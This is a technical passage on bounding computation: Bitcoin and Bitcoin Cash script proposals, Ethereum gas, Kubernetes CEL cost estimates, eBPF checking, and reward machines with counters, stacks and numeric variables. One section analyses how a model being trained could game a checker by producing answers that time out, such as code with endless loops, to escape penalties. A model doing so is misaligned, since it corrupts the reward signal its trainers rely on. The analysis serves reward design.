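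In *BIP 119 CTV activation client*, the pseudonymous developer /dev/fd0 (2026) published separate node software to activate BIP 119. Miners can signal support in their blocks from 30 March 2026 to 30 March 2027. The change needs support in 1,815 of the 2,016 blocks in a period, or 90%, and couldn't take effect before May 2027.

It is harder to tell whether everybody else agrees. In *Workshops and Activation for CHECKTEMPLATEVERIFY and CHECKSIGFROMSTACK*, /dev /fd0 (2025) reported asking businesses to review several proposals. Four entries appeared, none with an objection. Some organisations stayed out to avoid "politics and drama", so their silence is weak evidence of support.

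Even developers who want the same capability disagree about its design. *A Taproot-native (re-)bindable transaction bundle proposal* offers `OP_TEMPLATEHASH` as a simpler replacement for Rubin's operation. According to Bitcoin Index's *BIP-446 & BIP-448* (2026), the proposal became a pair of official drafts in March 2026, less than two weeks before signalling for BIP 119 began.

| Proposal | Addition to Script | Status in late 2026 |
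|---|---|---|
| BIP 347 | `OP_CAT` | specification complete, no activation plan in the proposal |
| BIP 119 | `OP_CHECKTEMPLATEVERIFY` | draft, with signalling open until March 2027 |
| BIPs 446 and 448 | `OP_TEMPLATEHASH`, bundled with two other operations | drafts |
| BIPs 440 and 441 | the cost budget and the fifteen operations | drafts |

The label "Complete" describes only the document. In *CAT in Tapscript (BIP-347)* (2024), a request to add the code to Bitcoin's main software, Sabouri warns that accepting the code would neither activate `OP_CAT` nor show that the community agrees. Russell and Moik's plan is still growing. Bitcoin Optech (2025) described four draft proposals, and In Bitcoin We Trust reports an updated version in five parts on 6 November 2026.

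The need for agreement also stops people who want more restrictions. BIP 110 would have added strict new rules with the support of only 55% of miners' computing power. *8 Hours, 2 Blocks, 0 Survivors* (In Bitcoin We Trust, 2026) describes how nodes run by BIP 110's supporters began rejecting other miners' blocks in August 2026. Their branch of the blockchain gained two blocks in eight hours and then stopped, while the main branch continued.

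### Computing somewhere else

Developers who can't change Script can move computation out of it. With BitVM, an operator runs a program on an ordinary computer, publishes the result and commits to the intermediate steps. If somebody finds a wrong step, Bitcoin's nodes check only that step in Script, and the operator loses a deposit. If nobody objects, the nodes run none of the program. Heilman and Sabouri say `OP_CAT` would make the newer BitVM2 smaller and remove a preparatory step that users currently have to trust.

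Other developers use a separate network with its own language. Simplicity, a language for the Bitcoin-linked network Liquid, leaves out loops and recursion so that a tool can calculate in advance a limit on the computing resources a program will use. Stacks, another linked network, uses Clarity. Coin Insider's *Stacks 4.1 Hard Fork Set for Bitcoin Block 979,500* (2026) reports that all participating voters approved Clarity's latest revision by 1 December 2026, and that Stacks expected to switch around 9 December. The change didn't need approval from Bitcoin's nodes, since they don't run Clarity programs. Kubernetes similarly kept its core format plain, while its users added loops in Helm.

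### Bitcoin Cash adds loops

Bitcoin Cash, which split from Bitcoin in 2017, has extended Script directly. In May 2018 it restored `OP_CAT`, three bitwise operations, division and remainders, and replaced the three cutting operations with a single `OP_SPLIT`. It kept a cap on item size to prevent the doubling attack.

It still had no loops, so a script that added up the coins in a transaction had to repeat the addition for every coin it allowed for, like an SQL query with one join per level of management. Dreyzehner (2021), in *CHIP-2021-05 Loops*, proposed `OP_BEGIN`, which remembers a position in the script, and `OP_UNTIL`, which goes back there if the top item is zero. His example adds up any number of coins:

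```
<0> <0>
OP_BEGIN
  OP_OVER OP_UTXOVALUE OP_ADD
  OP_SWAP OP_1ADD OP_SWAP
  OP_OVER OP_TXINPUTCOUNT OP_EQUAL
OP_UNTIL
OP_NIP
```

The stack holds the number of coins counted so far and their total value. With coins worth 5, 7 and 9, it goes from (0, 0) to (1, 5), (2, 12) and (3, 21). The count then equals the number of coins, so the loop ends, and `OP_NIP` removes the count.

Neither instruction limits the number of iterations, though Dreyzehner calls these loops "bounded". His first version counted repeated bytes towards the limit on script length. A supporter in the discussion *CHIP 2021-05 Bounded Looping Operations* compared this to a macro, because a loop could do no more than a 10,000-byte script with every iteration written out. Another participant worried about small scripts that repeat computationally intensive signature checks, since nodes had used a transaction's size to estimate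 roughly how much computation it needed.

In December 2024, Dreyzehner removed the byte counter and relied instead on general processing limits that grow with transaction size. Bitcoin Cash activated those limits in 2025, according to its *2026 Layla Upgrade Lock-in CHIP Endorsements Thread*. The *2026-05-15 Network Upgrade Specification* (imaginary_username, 2026) scheduled loops, functions and further bit operations for 15 May 2026.

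Bitcoin Cashtoken Club's *"Layla" Upgrade Successfully Unlocks CashVM* (2026), a promotional announcement, reports that the upgrade went live and calls the new language Turing-complete. That may be right if one ignores execution limits, as the definition of Turing completeness allows. Every script still ends, because a node stops any script that exceeds its limit. But the length of a script no longer shows how many instructions it will execute, so nodes have to keep count while it runs.

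## Limiting steps instead of limiting the language

Ethereum has always counted steps at run time, and Bitcoin Cash now does too. Ethereum's programs, called contracts, can loop and call each other freely, but a node stops any contract that uses up its budget of steps. A cap on steps, time, memory or fees is called a resource limit. It works for programs in any language because it limits what a program uses without restricting what its author can write.

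### Gas in Ethereum

Ethereum measures computation in units called gas and assigns an amount to every operation. *Gas and fees*, a guide for Ethereum developers, lists 3 gas for putting a number on the stack and 22,100 for writing to an empty storage slot. Each transaction also uses 21,000 gas before any code runs. The sender limits how much gas the transaction may use.

This contract counts upwards, stores each number in its own slot and never stops:

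```
      PUSH1 0
loop: JUMPDEST
      PUSH1 1
      ADD
      DUP1
      DUP1
      SSTORE
      PUSH1 loop
      JUMP
```

`JUMPDEST` marks the place to jump back to, `DUP1` copies the top item of the stack, and `SSTORE` writes to storage. The seven cheap instructions in the loop cost 24 gas together, so each round costs 22,124. With a limit of 100,000, the run goes like this:

| Step | Gas used | Gas left |
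|---|---|---|
| base charge | 21,000 | 79,000 |
| `PUSH1 0` | 3 | 78,997 |
| round 1 stores 1 | 22,124 | 56,873 |
| round 2 stores 2 | 22,124 | 34,749 |
| round 3 stores 3 | 22,124 | 12,625 |
| round 4, up to `SSTORE` | 13 | 12,612 |
| `SSTORE` | needs 22,100 | the run fails |

The node then undoes the three writes, but the sender still pays for all 100,000 units of gas, which is 0.0012 ether at 12 gwei a unit. A gwei is a billionth of an ether, Ethereum's currency. If the loop had stopped after three numbers, they would have stayed in storage and the sender would have got the unused gas back.

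The gas count depends only on the program and its data, so every node gets the same result. With a limit in seconds, a fast node might finish a contract that timed out on a slow one, and their records of who owns what would differ.

Each block also has a gas limit, and the minimum price of gas rises by 12.5% after every full block. In the guide's example, the price starts at 0.1 gwei and passes 10,000 gwei by the hundredth block, so filling blocks with pointless work soon becomes very expensive.

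### Finite but far too long

Total languages can still need step limits, even though every program in them finishes. As Vartanian writes in his Increment article, "finite isn't a very restrictive limit". According to Dhall's tutorial, there is no upper bound on how long a program may take.

An extreme example fits in about a dozen lines. Gabriella439, in *Ackermann function in Dhall*, starts with a function that adds one. (The account belongs to Gabriella Gonzalez, Dhall's creator.) The program builds each new function by applying the previous one *n* + 1 times, starting from 1:

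| Level | Result for input *n* |
|---|---|
| 0 | *n* + 1 |
| 1 | *n* + 2 |
| 2 | 2*n* + 3 |
| 3 | 2^(*n*+3) − 3 |

At level 4, input 0 gives 13 and input 1 gives 65,533. Input 2 gives 2^65,536 − 3, a number with 19,729 digits, which the program has to reach by repeatedly adding one. A computer that had made a billion billion additions every second since the Big Bang would have reached only a 36-digit number.

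Dhall's termination guarantee is still useful to its tools, which can simplify a function before anyone supplies its arguments, but it doesn't replace a resource limit.

### Pricing a rule before it runs

Several other systems count steps more crudely than Ethereum. WebAssembly is a compact code format that runs in browsers and on servers. Some programs that run it can give code a supply of "fuel", reduce the supply as the code executes instructions, and stop the code when the fuel runs out.

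SQL Server, Microsoft's database, caps the number of rounds in a recursive query. The cap would stop Ada's endless count of levels in the staff table, but it doesn't limit the size of each round. A query that starts with one row and doubles the number each round has more than a million rows after 20 rounds.

Kubernetes can reject some expensive programs before they run. Its users write rules in the Common Expression Language (CEL), such as `self.minReplicas <= self.replicas`, and the API server, which receives all changes to the cluster, checks new settings against them. CEL isn't Turing-complete. Kubernetes (2022) explains that a tool can therefore calculate the worst-case cost of any rule in advance. This rule checks that two lists have no entry in common:

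```
self.set1.all(e, !(e in self.set2))
```

If each list can have up to 100 entries, the worst case is 10,000 comparisons. With up to 10,000 entries each, it is 100 million. If the author sets no maximum length, the estimate may be so high that the API server rejects the rule. Setting a maximum usually prevents this.

Kubernetes' documentation counts a simple comparison as 1 unit and a regex search as roughly the length of the pattern times the length of the text, which is the worst case for Go's version of RE2. Such a low estimate would not have been possible with a backtracking engine.

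The API server also measures the actual computation during each evaluation, in case the estimate was too low. The Kubernetes software package *cel* (2024) limits each expression to 1,000,000 units, or roughly a tenth of a second. All the rules for one resource may together use 10,000,000 units.

### The checker inside Linux

Linux lets administrators load small programs, called eBPF programs, into the kernel, the core of the operating system, for instance to filter network traffic. A program that never finished could freeze the machine. A checker therefore simulates each program first and rejects it unless it can show that the program will finish and use memory safely.

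*A different approach to BPF loops* (Corbet, 2021) describes how the rules loosened. The checker originally allowed no loops, so programmers had to write out every iteration. Since Linux 5.3, released in 2019, it has accepted a loop if its simulation shows that the loop ends within the instruction limit.

*Did you know? eBPF program size limit* (2023) gives the limit on this analysis as one million instructions. Users without special permissions are still limited to programs of 4,096 instructions. Branches can use up the one million quickly because the checker may have to follow both sides. Twenty yes-or-no branches in a row give it 1,048,576 paths to follow, unless it detects that some lead to the same state. The developers of Cilium, a large networking project, regularly adjust their code to pass the checker.

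In 2021 Joanne Koong proposed `bpf_loop()`, a kernel function that runs a piece of code a stated number of times. This guarantees that the loop ends, so the checker doesn't have to simulate every iteration. For one program, this cut checking time from nearly 30 seconds to 0.15 seconds. To search a list of unknown length, a programmer sets a maximum number of iterations and stops early, much as Buck's users did when they could no longer use `while`.

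A program can still run for a long time despite the limits on iterations and nesting, which Corbet expected to rule out programs that run almost forever. Three nested loops of 10,000 iterations each make a trillion calls, which take about 17 minutes at a billion calls a second. The abstract of a 2023 Linux Plumbers Conference talk, *When BPF programs need to die*, reports that a program using `bpf_loop()` can stall the kernel.

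In *Kernel extension verification is untenable*, Jia, Sahu and colleagues (2023) argue more broadly that the kernel functions available to eBPF programs have become escape hatches, which developers add to get around the checker's limits. A program that has passed the check can call these functions and violate every guarantee the check is supposed to give.

A reader of Corbet's article asked why Linux needs a checker when it could count instructions at run time instead. Others replied that counting would slow down code that is meant to be fast, and that Linux would still need the checker for memory safety. Stopping a program halfway is also harder in a kernel than on a blockchain. Ethereum can undo everything a contract has written, but an interrupted kernel program may leave memory or other resources unreleased.

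| System | What it counts | When | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | priced operations | during the run | the node undoes all changes and the sender pays |
| WebAssembly with fuel | instructions | during the run | the code stops with an error |
| SQL Server | rounds of recursion | during the run | the query fails |
| Kubernetes | priced operations | before storing a rule, and during the run | the server rejects the rule or stops it |
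| Linux eBPF | simulated instructions | before the run | the kernel refuses the program |

### What a budget leaves unknown

Running a program for a million steps on a given input shows whether it stops within that limit. This was already possible in every Turing-complete language, and it gives no information about other inputs or about whether the output is right. For example, a version of the door program from the first section could ignore the events and immediately return `False`. It would stay within any reasonable step budget but never raise the alarm.

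If the step budget grows with the input, as Bitcoin Cash's limits do, some questions about all inputs remain undecidable. For example, program W in the first section runs another program for as many steps as its list has entries, so it fits within a budget that is a large enough multiple of the list's length. Still, no procedure can decide in general whether such a program ever raises its alarm.

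A fixed budget makes these questions decidable in principle. A program that stops after a million steps can read only a limited part of its input, so a checker could try every possibility for that part. But this is infeasible even if the part is only 300 bits long, because 300 bits have 2³⁰⁰ possible values, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Because CEL is restricted, Kubernetes can reject a rule in advance if it would take too much computation. If the only safeguard is a step limit, users don't find out that a program takes too much computation until it fails.

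### Wrong prices

A budget protects a system only if the prices reflect the real work. In 2016 attackers exploited Ethereum operations that were far too cheap. One of them, `EXTCODESIZE`, looks up the length of another contract's code. It cost 20 gas but could force a node to read from disk, so a million gas paid for up to 50,000 lookups. The Ethereum Foundation (2016) reported that many users were struggling to get transactions into blocks. It asked miners to lower the gas limit to 500,000 temporarily, while developers prepared the new prices that Buterin (2016), in *EIP-150*, had proposed:

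| Operation | Old price | New price |
|---|---|---|
| `EXTCODESIZE` (length of a contract's code) | 20 | 700 |
| `BALANCE` (an account's money) | 20 | 400 |
| `SLOAD` (read a storage slot) | 50 | 200 |
| `CALL` (run another contract) | 40 | 700 |
| `SELFDESTRUCT` (delete a contract) | 0 | 5,000 |

At the new price, a million gas pays for only about 1,400 lookups of code length, but this still wasn't enough. *EIP-2929*, an Ethereum Improvement Proposal, quotes researchers who replayed the old attacks and found that each malicious transaction took 20 to 80 seconds, compared with a few milliseconds for an average one. The proposal raises the prices of such operations again, by a factor of about three.

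The prices don't stay right partly because the same operation takes more work as the data grows. The Ethereum Foundation (2021) explains that finding an account takes eight or nine database lookups, scattered in the worst possible way for a database, and that Ethereum's growth has made price increases necessary. Russell and Moik timed their slowest Bitcoin scripts to avoid this kind of mistake, but they couldn't measure how long an operation would take years later.

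Estimates of how much computation a rule needs can also be too high. Red Hat describes a bug in the Kubernetes estimator, which ignored the declared maximum length of fields that can hold either a number or text. The estimates were so high that authors couldn't use even rules that needed little computation on those fields.

### The budget as an input

Changing the gas charge for an operation can break a program that was correct before. In 2016 many Ethereum contracts that called another contract passed on all their remaining gas except 40, the charge for the call itself. With 10,000 gas left, a contract would pass on 9,960. At the new charge of 700, it would need 10,660 gas, more than it had, and the call would fail.

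Buterin therefore changed the rule for calls as well. If a contract tries to pass on too much gas, the call now goes ahead with all but one sixty-fourth of what remains after the call's own fee is deducted. In the example, 9,300 gas remains and the other contract receives 9,155.

A later proposal to increase the gas required to read storage offered no such protection. ChainSecurity reports that engineers found several contracts that indirectly relied on fixed gas requirements. Some had functions that fit within a 2,300 gas allowance under the old requirement but might exceed it under the new one. Predicting what a contract will do requires knowing how much gas each operation uses and how much is available, as well as the code and the data.

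### What to return when time runs out

Kubernetes administrators can write admission policies in CEL to control which changes the cluster accepts. If a policy exceeds its computation limit, the API server stops evaluating it, and a setting called `failurePolicy` determines what happens next, as a Kubernetes release note explains. The administrator can choose to reject the change, which may block a large but harmless request, or to ignore the failure, which means an attacker can bypass the policy with a request that takes too much computation to check.

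The value a reward function assigns on time-out is part of what the agent learns to maximise. Suppose a program checks a model's answers and gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one, and *v* if the check times out. Suppose also that the model can write answers that always time out, for instance by including an endless loop in code that the checker runs.

On a hard problem, the model's honest answers are right 10% of the time. Their average reward is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so training favours time-outs whenever *v* is above −0.8.

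The obvious remedy is to set *v* to −1, but this can penalise good work. On an easier problem, the model can use either of two methods:

| Method | Right | Times out | Average reward | With *v* = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| careful | 80% | half the time, whether right or wrong | 0.3 + *v*/2 | −0.2 |
| quick | 50% | never | 0 | 0 |

When *v* is −1, training favours the quick method, although the careful one is right more often. The careful method gets a higher reward only if *v* is above −0.6, but then timing out gets a higher reward than an honest attempt at the hard problem. No single value of *v* gives the right incentive in both cases.

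The designer could instead leave timed-out answers out of training, so that training neither encourages nor discourages them directly. This works for both problems in the example. But a model that can predict which of its answers are likely to be wrong can still avoid the −1 by making those answers time out. A longer time limit helps with honest answers that are slow to check, but it takes more computation, and an endless loop will still time out.

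## Reward machines with counters, stacks and numeric variables

A reward machine escapes most of the time-out problem, because finding the next reward takes one lookup in a finite table. The table resembles the one for the door in the first section, with a reward added to each entry. In an example from Toro Icarte and colleagues, an agent on a grid has to bring coffee to an office without stepping on a decoration:

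| Machine state | on *coffee* | on *office* | on *decoration* |
|---|---|---|---|
| no coffee yet | has coffee, reward 0 | no coffee yet, reward 0 | end, reward 0 |
| has coffee | has coffee, reward 0 | end, reward 1 | end, reward 0 |

After each move, a labelling function takes the old state *s*, the action *a* and the new state *s′*, and returns the set of events that have just occurred, such as {*coffee*} when the agent arrives at a coffee machine. If the set is empty, the reward machine stays in its current state and gives no reward. The labelling function can be arbitrary code, and if its labels are wrong, the table can give the wrong rewards.

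Walking into the office earns the agent a reward of 1 with coffee and 0 without it, so the agent can't choose well from its position alone. Its policy, the rule it uses to pick actions, has to depend on its position and the machine state. On a grid of 100 squares, that makes 200 cases.

A tool can inspect the table and confirm, for instance, that no sequence of events ever earns more than 1. Learning algorithms can use the table too. Suppose the agent enters the office before it has found any coffee. An ordinary algorithm learns only that this earned nothing, but one that uses the table can also learn that the same move would have earned 1 if the agent had been carrying coffee. Toro Icarte and colleagues generate one such hypothetical experience per machine state after every move. They prove that Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated future rewards, still finds an optimal policy when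 it also learns from these experiences, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

Another of their methods learns a separate policy for each transition, such as fetching the coffee. It learns quickly but can settle on a worse route, because the fetching policy takes the agent to the nearest coffee machine even when another one would shorten the whole trip.

The full definition also contains an escape hatch. A machine state can return a reward function over *s*, *a* and *s′* instead of a number, so a machine with a single state can wrap any program that scores one move at a time. This is the reward version of `approve if decide(x)`. Toro Icarte and colleagues call a machine that returns only numbers a simple reward machine, and the comparisons below concern these machines.

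A reward machine can count to three with four states, but it can't count without a limit. Toro Icarte and colleagues give counting visits to a state as an example of what their machines can't express. Expressing this would require an external memory, which they left to future work, and other researchers have since added several kinds.

### Adding counters

*Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) adds whole-number counters to reward machines. A transition may depend on whether each counter is zero, and may change each counter by adding or subtracting a constant. In the paper's example, a grid contains squares marked with letters. The agent has to visit A until that square changes to B, then visit B once, and then visit C as many times as it visited A. The number of visits to A varies between episodes.

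One counter and two states are enough:

| Event | State afterwards | Counter | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | counting A | 0 | |
| A | counting A | 1 | 0 |
| A | counting A | 2 | 0 |
| A | counting A | 3 | 0 |
| B | counting C | 3 | 0 |
| C | counting C | 2 | 0 |
| C | counting C | 1 | 0 |
| C | end | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, the third C lowers the counter to zero, and then a silent transition, which needs no event, ends the task and gives the reward.

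The version with a counter has two states and is easy to read. An ordinary reward machine can do the same job up to a fixed limit, but needs a state for every value of the counter. For up to 100 visits to A, it needs 101 states for counting up and another 100 for counting down. Bester and colleagues report that they needed complex algorithms to generate the reward machines for their experiments, and that such machines are hard to check for correctness.

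In a similar task, the agent with a counter needed fewer moves to learn than agents with ordinary reward machines. The comparison favours the counter somewhat, because the other agents had a separate machine for each number of visits and had to learn several policies, when one larger machine could have covered every number up to a limit. On a task that required no counting (delivering one item of mail), the two approaches did about equally well.

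A second counter makes the language Turing-complete. The doubling program from the first section needs only one state and two silent transitions:

- If A is above zero, lower A by one and raise B by two.
- If A is zero, end and pay 1.

Any other two-counter program translates the same way, with one state per line, so no procedure can decide for every such machine whether it can ever give a reward. Silent transitions also reintroduce the time-out problem, because a machine can loop through them forever and never return a reward for the agent's last move.

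Bester and colleagues present this power as an advantage, but their claim that the machines can model rewards in any formal language is too strong. Some formal languages cannot be recognised by any computer program. For others, every program that recognises the language runs forever on some inputs, so it could fail to give a learning agent the reward it needs after every move.

### A stack for the way back

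*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds only a single stack, a smaller extension. Each transition may depend on the machine's state, the event and the top stack symbol, and may replace that symbol with others. The machine is deterministic.

Their main example is a maze in which the agent has to find a treasure and return to the exit by exactly the path it came. The machine pushes each direction on the way in. On the way back, each move has to reverse the direction on top, which the machine then removes:

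| Move | Stack afterwards, with the top first |
|---|---|
| right | right |
| right | right, right |
| up, reaching the treasure | up, right, right |
| down | right, right |
| left | right |
| left, reaching the exit | (empty) |

If the agent went left immediately after finding the treasure, the machine would compare *left* with the *up* on top of the stack, and the attempt would fail.

One counter amounts to a stack with a single kind of symbol, so it can't remember the order of the directions. Two counters can express everything that one stack can, so a stack is strictly between one counter and two in expressiveness.

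However, two counters are an inefficient way to remember a path. Varricchione and colleagues programmed a counting automaton that stores the path as a number in base 4, with one digit per move. At step *i*, it adds 4^*i* times the digit for the direction. Each transition can add only a constant, so the automaton has to add 4 repeatedly. At step 20, recording a move down takes about 275 billion additions.

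### What the agent sees of the stack

The agent's policy has to take the stack into account, and the number of possible stacks grows exponentially. With *g* symbols and at most *n* pushes, there are 1 + *g* + *g*² + … + *g*^*n* of them. A policy that sees only the top *k* symbols has to distinguish far fewer:

| What the agent sees, with four directions and up to 20 pushes | Cases |
|---|---|
| the whole stack | 1,466,015,503,701 |
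| the top two symbols | 21 |
| the top symbol | 5 |

The five cases are the four directions and the empty stack. In the maze, the agent only needs to see the top symbol, because it determines the next move on the way back. The machine still keeps the whole stack, so hiding the rest from the agent doesn't change which paths earn the reward.

Varricchione and colleagues also give a test for whether the top *k* stack symbols are enough in other tasks. A tool computes the best achievable reward from every combination of position, machine state and stack, with a limit on the stack's height. Using only the top *k* symbols loses nothing if all stacks that share them have the same value and the same best actions. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, if later rewards count for less in the maze, a tall stack has a lower value than a short one with the same top, but the best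 next move is the same.

Sometimes the agent needs the whole stack. In another task, the stack holds one symbol for each of one to five paint stains, and the agent has to request the right amount of soap. An agent given only the top symbol can detect that there is paint, but not how much. Agents did better when given more symbols, and only the one given all five reached the best result.

The maze experiment compared four agents on mazes of three sizes:

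| Agent | 5 × 5 | 10 × 10 | 20 × 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| stack, sees the top symbol | learned | learned | learned |
| stack, sees everything | learned | failed | failed |
| counters, ordinary Q-learning | learned | failed | failed |
| counters, with imagined experiences | failed | failed | failed |

The counting agents may have failed because they ran out of time. Episodes also ended after a fixed amount of real time, which the long additions probably used up. The last agent made the problem worse by generating an imagined experience for every possible combination of counter values.

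Counters did better on the letter task, where the agent that used a counter and imagined experiences matched the one that saw the top of the stack, though its results varied more. The counter takes few values in that task, so the agent has few combinations to imagine. Varricchione and colleagues conclude that designers should choose between stacks and counters case by case.

They also tested a continuous environment in which the agent touches eight numbered balls, then repeatedly touches one of two others, depending on whether the number on top of the stack is even or odd. On the larger map, only the agent with the machine learned the task. An agent with a recurrent neural network didn't; it had to learn which past events to remember, whereas the stack stored exactly what the task required.

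### Numbers and quantifiers as shorthand

Some extensions add numbers without adding expressive power. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks* (Levina, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that has to collect boxes in any order and deliver them to a station. An ordinary reward machine needs a state for every set of boxes the agent may already have delivered, so *N* boxes require 2^*N* states, or 1,048,576 for 20 boxes.

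Levina and colleagues' numeric reward machine uses a variable for the number of boxes left. A transition can test whether the variable has just decreased, reached its final value or stayed the same. Every variable is a bounded integer, so a tool can translate the machine into an ordinary reward machine. They exclude continuous variables because the translated machine would have infinitely many states.

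The shorthand helps the author of the machine, but not the agent. One state of the short machine stands for many stages of the task, so an agent that learned from it directly would keep overwriting what it learned at earlier stages. A tool therefore has to unfold the machine before training. Imagined experiences also become unreliable in this task, because a square is empty once the agent has collected its box, and the algorithm can't use a later visit to learn what would happen if the box were still there. Levina and colleagues deal with the size problem by having the agent learn one policy per box and a separate rule for choosing the next box.

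First-order reward machines shorten the conditions on the arrows by writing them in *first-order* logic, where a formula can refer to all or some of the objects with a given property. *FORM* (Ardon, Parac and colleagues, 2025) uses the task of visiting every yellow checkpoint, then any blue one, then the goal. An ordinary reward machine lists the checkpoints by name and needs separate states for the different orders of visiting them. A first-order machine needs one arrow labelled "all yellow" and another labelled "some blue", and the same machine works on a map with more checkpoints.

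To evaluate "all yellow", the machine keeps every observation since it entered its current state. This list can grow without limit, but the result depends only on which checkpoints appear in it, not how often. With 20 yellow checkpoints, there are again 1,048,576 possible sets. The first-order machine is therefore also a shorthand, as long as there are finitely many objects.

### Numbers that only set the reward

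A number can also affect the reward without affecting the machine's next state. In *Numeric Reward Machines* (Levina, Pappas and colleagues, 2024), an agent that has to visit several objects in order receives a reward after every move equal to the negative of its distance to the next object. The machine changes state only when the agent reaches that object.

A simpler version pays a fixed amount *r* whenever the agent gets closer to an object and *R* when it arrives. This can reward dithering. Suppose the agent stands between two suitable objects, so that every move brings it closer to one of them, and suppose *R* = 1 and γ = 0.9:

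| Payment *r* for getting closer | Total if it arrives in 2 steps | Total if it arrives in 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 1.61 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.69 |

With the larger value of *r*, the agent's best strategy is to walk back and forth. Levina and colleagues prove that the agent prefers the shortest path in such cases if *r* is below *R*(1 − γ), which is 0.1 here. They could derive this condition because the reward rule is simple enough to write out as a sum.

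SPECTRL, a specification language by Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani, compiles a task into an automaton with numeric registers. Varricchione and colleagues explain that the registers record how well the agent has completed subtasks and respected constraints, so that the reward can reflect partial success. Although these registers resemble those of a counting automaton, they aren't used to describe more complicated sequences of events.

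### Specifications that store what they read

The Runtime Monitoring Language (RML) goes much further. Engineers use it to check the behaviour of running systems, and Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, turn its specifications into rewards. This one requires some number of *a* events followed by equally many *b* events:

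```
Main = A<1>;
A<n> = a (A<n+1> or B<n-1>);
B<n> = if (n > 0) b B<n-1> else b;
```

After each event, the monitor replaces the specification with whatever remains of it:

| Event | What remains |
|---|---|
| (start) | `A<1>` |
| *a* | `A<2>` or `B<0>` |
| *a* | `A<3>` or `B<1>` |
| *b* | `B<0>` |
| *b* | nothing, so the task is complete |

These remainders serve as machine states. Since *n* has no upper limit, there can be infinitely many of them, and Donnelly and colleagues acknowledge that table-based learning is then not guaranteed in general to find a good policy. Their experiments used tasks with finitely many remainders.

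An RML specification can also store a value from an event. For example, it can require an agent that moved north by any distance *y* to move south by the same *y*. In one experiment, visiting A gave the agent a number from 1 to 10, and the agent later had to visit D that many times. RML agents learned the task for every number. Agents with counting automata failed for numbers above 3, but only because Donnelly and colleagues had not defined events for larger numbers. The experiment shows that listing every value in advance is inconvenient, but it doesn't show a limit on what counters can compute.

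A counting automaton can use the same number of states and counters for every *M* in a task where the agent has to visit C if it saw A fewer than *M* times, and D otherwise. Donnelly and colleagues also claim that the automaton grows with *M* in this task, because a counter can be tested only for zero. But the automaton can set a counter to *M* at the start and lower it by one at each A until it reaches zero. With *M* = 3, two visits to A leave the counter at 1, so the agent has to visit C, and three or more leave it at 0, so the agent has to visit D.

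Another experiment supports the case for visible structure: an agent that could see what remained of the specification learned the task, while one that received rewards from the same specification but couldn't see what remained didn't learn it reliably.

Donnelly and colleagues leave open which questions about RML specifications are decidable. Their examples already contain addition, subtraction, a comparison with zero and definitions that refer to themselves. If a definition may carry two numbers instead of one, this line is the doubling program again:

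```
L<m,n> = if (m > 0) tick L<m-1,n+2> else stop;
```

Other two-counter programs would translate in the same way, and no procedure could decide in general whether such a specification can ever succeed.

### Arithmetic in temporal logic

Temporal logic describes sequences of events with words such as "always", "eventually" and "next". The coffee task becomes "eventually coffee, and after that eventually the office, and never a decoration". A tool can translate such a formula into a reward machine.

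Signal temporal logic and truncated linear temporal logic, which researchers have also used to specify rewards, add numeric comparisons, as in "the speed is always below 2". If a formula compares measurements only with constants, the labelling function can output the result of each comparison as an event, and a finite-state machine is enough to check the formula. The reward can also depend on the margin, so that it is larger when the speed stays well below 2.

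The situation changes if a formula can relate a number to its value one step earlier. It can then describe a line of a two-counter program:

```
always (if line = 2, then next line = 3
        and next A = A - 1 and next B = B)
```

Suppose a formula contains one such condition for every line of the program and also requires that the program starts correctly and eventually stops. Some sequence of values satisfies this formula if and only if the program stops, so no procedure can decide for every formula whether any episode could earn the reward. Checking a recorded episode is still easy because a tool only has to go through it step by step.

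### What a checker can decide

For a reward specification, reachability means that some sequence of events can earn the reward, and equivalence means that two versions always pay the same. A designer who tightens a specification may also ask about inclusion, that is, whether the old version rewards every sequence that the new one rewards. If it does, the new version hasn't opened a loophole. Standard results about automata give these answers for specifications whose rewards come from a finite list:

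| Specification | Reachability | Equivalence | Inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary, bounded numeric, or first-order with finitely many objects | decidable | decidable | decidable |
| one counter | decidable | decidable | undecidable |
| one stack | decidable | decidable | undecidable |
| two or more counters | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |
| temporal logic, comparisons with constants only | decidable | decidable | decidable |
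| temporal logic with arithmetic between steps | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |
| RML | open | open | open |

Equivalence can be looser when rewards are random. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) shows that two machines lead to the same optimal policy if they give the same average reward at every step. A machine that always gives 1 for a delivery can therefore replace one that gives a random reward between 0.9 and 1.1 with an average of 1.

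Inclusion is undecidable even for machines with one counter each, because two such machines can each check one counter of a two-counter program. Both machines read a log that is supposed to list each line the program ran and the result of each zero test. The new machine uses its counter to track A, and rewards the log if it ends in "stop" and is correct about the order of the lines and everything involving A. The old machine tracks B, and rewards the log if it ends in "stop" and contains an error about B. The old machine rewards every log that the new one rewards exactly when no fully correct log ends in "stop", meaning that the program runs forever.

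Useful checks are still possible when one of the two machines is finite-state, because a tool can run it alongside the other without a second counter or stack. The designer of the maze task can therefore check whether the machine ever rewards an episode in which the agent broke a decoration. Many safety rules are simple enough to check this way, even when the task needs a stack.

### Finite episodes

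Training usually stops each episode after a fixed number of moves. Bester and colleagues use this to limit their counters. If an episode has at most *H* moves and no transition adds more than *m*, no counter can exceed *H* × *m*. A tool can then treat each combination of machine state and counter values as a separate state, and all three questions become decidable. With *H* = 1,000 and *m* = 1:

| Machine | States before the end | States after unfolding |
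|---|---|---|
| letter task, one counter | 2 | 2,002 |
| mail and coffee task, two counters | 3 | 3,006,003 |

In the second task, the agent collects a varying number of letters, makes one coffee for each recipient and delivers everything, so the machine has to remember both numbers. A tool can easily compare two versions of the letter machine, because it has to examine at most about four million pairs of states. For the second task, there may be nine trillion pairs. In the maze, even 20 moves allow 1.5 trillion possible stacks, although a tool can still answer the reachability question without listing them all.

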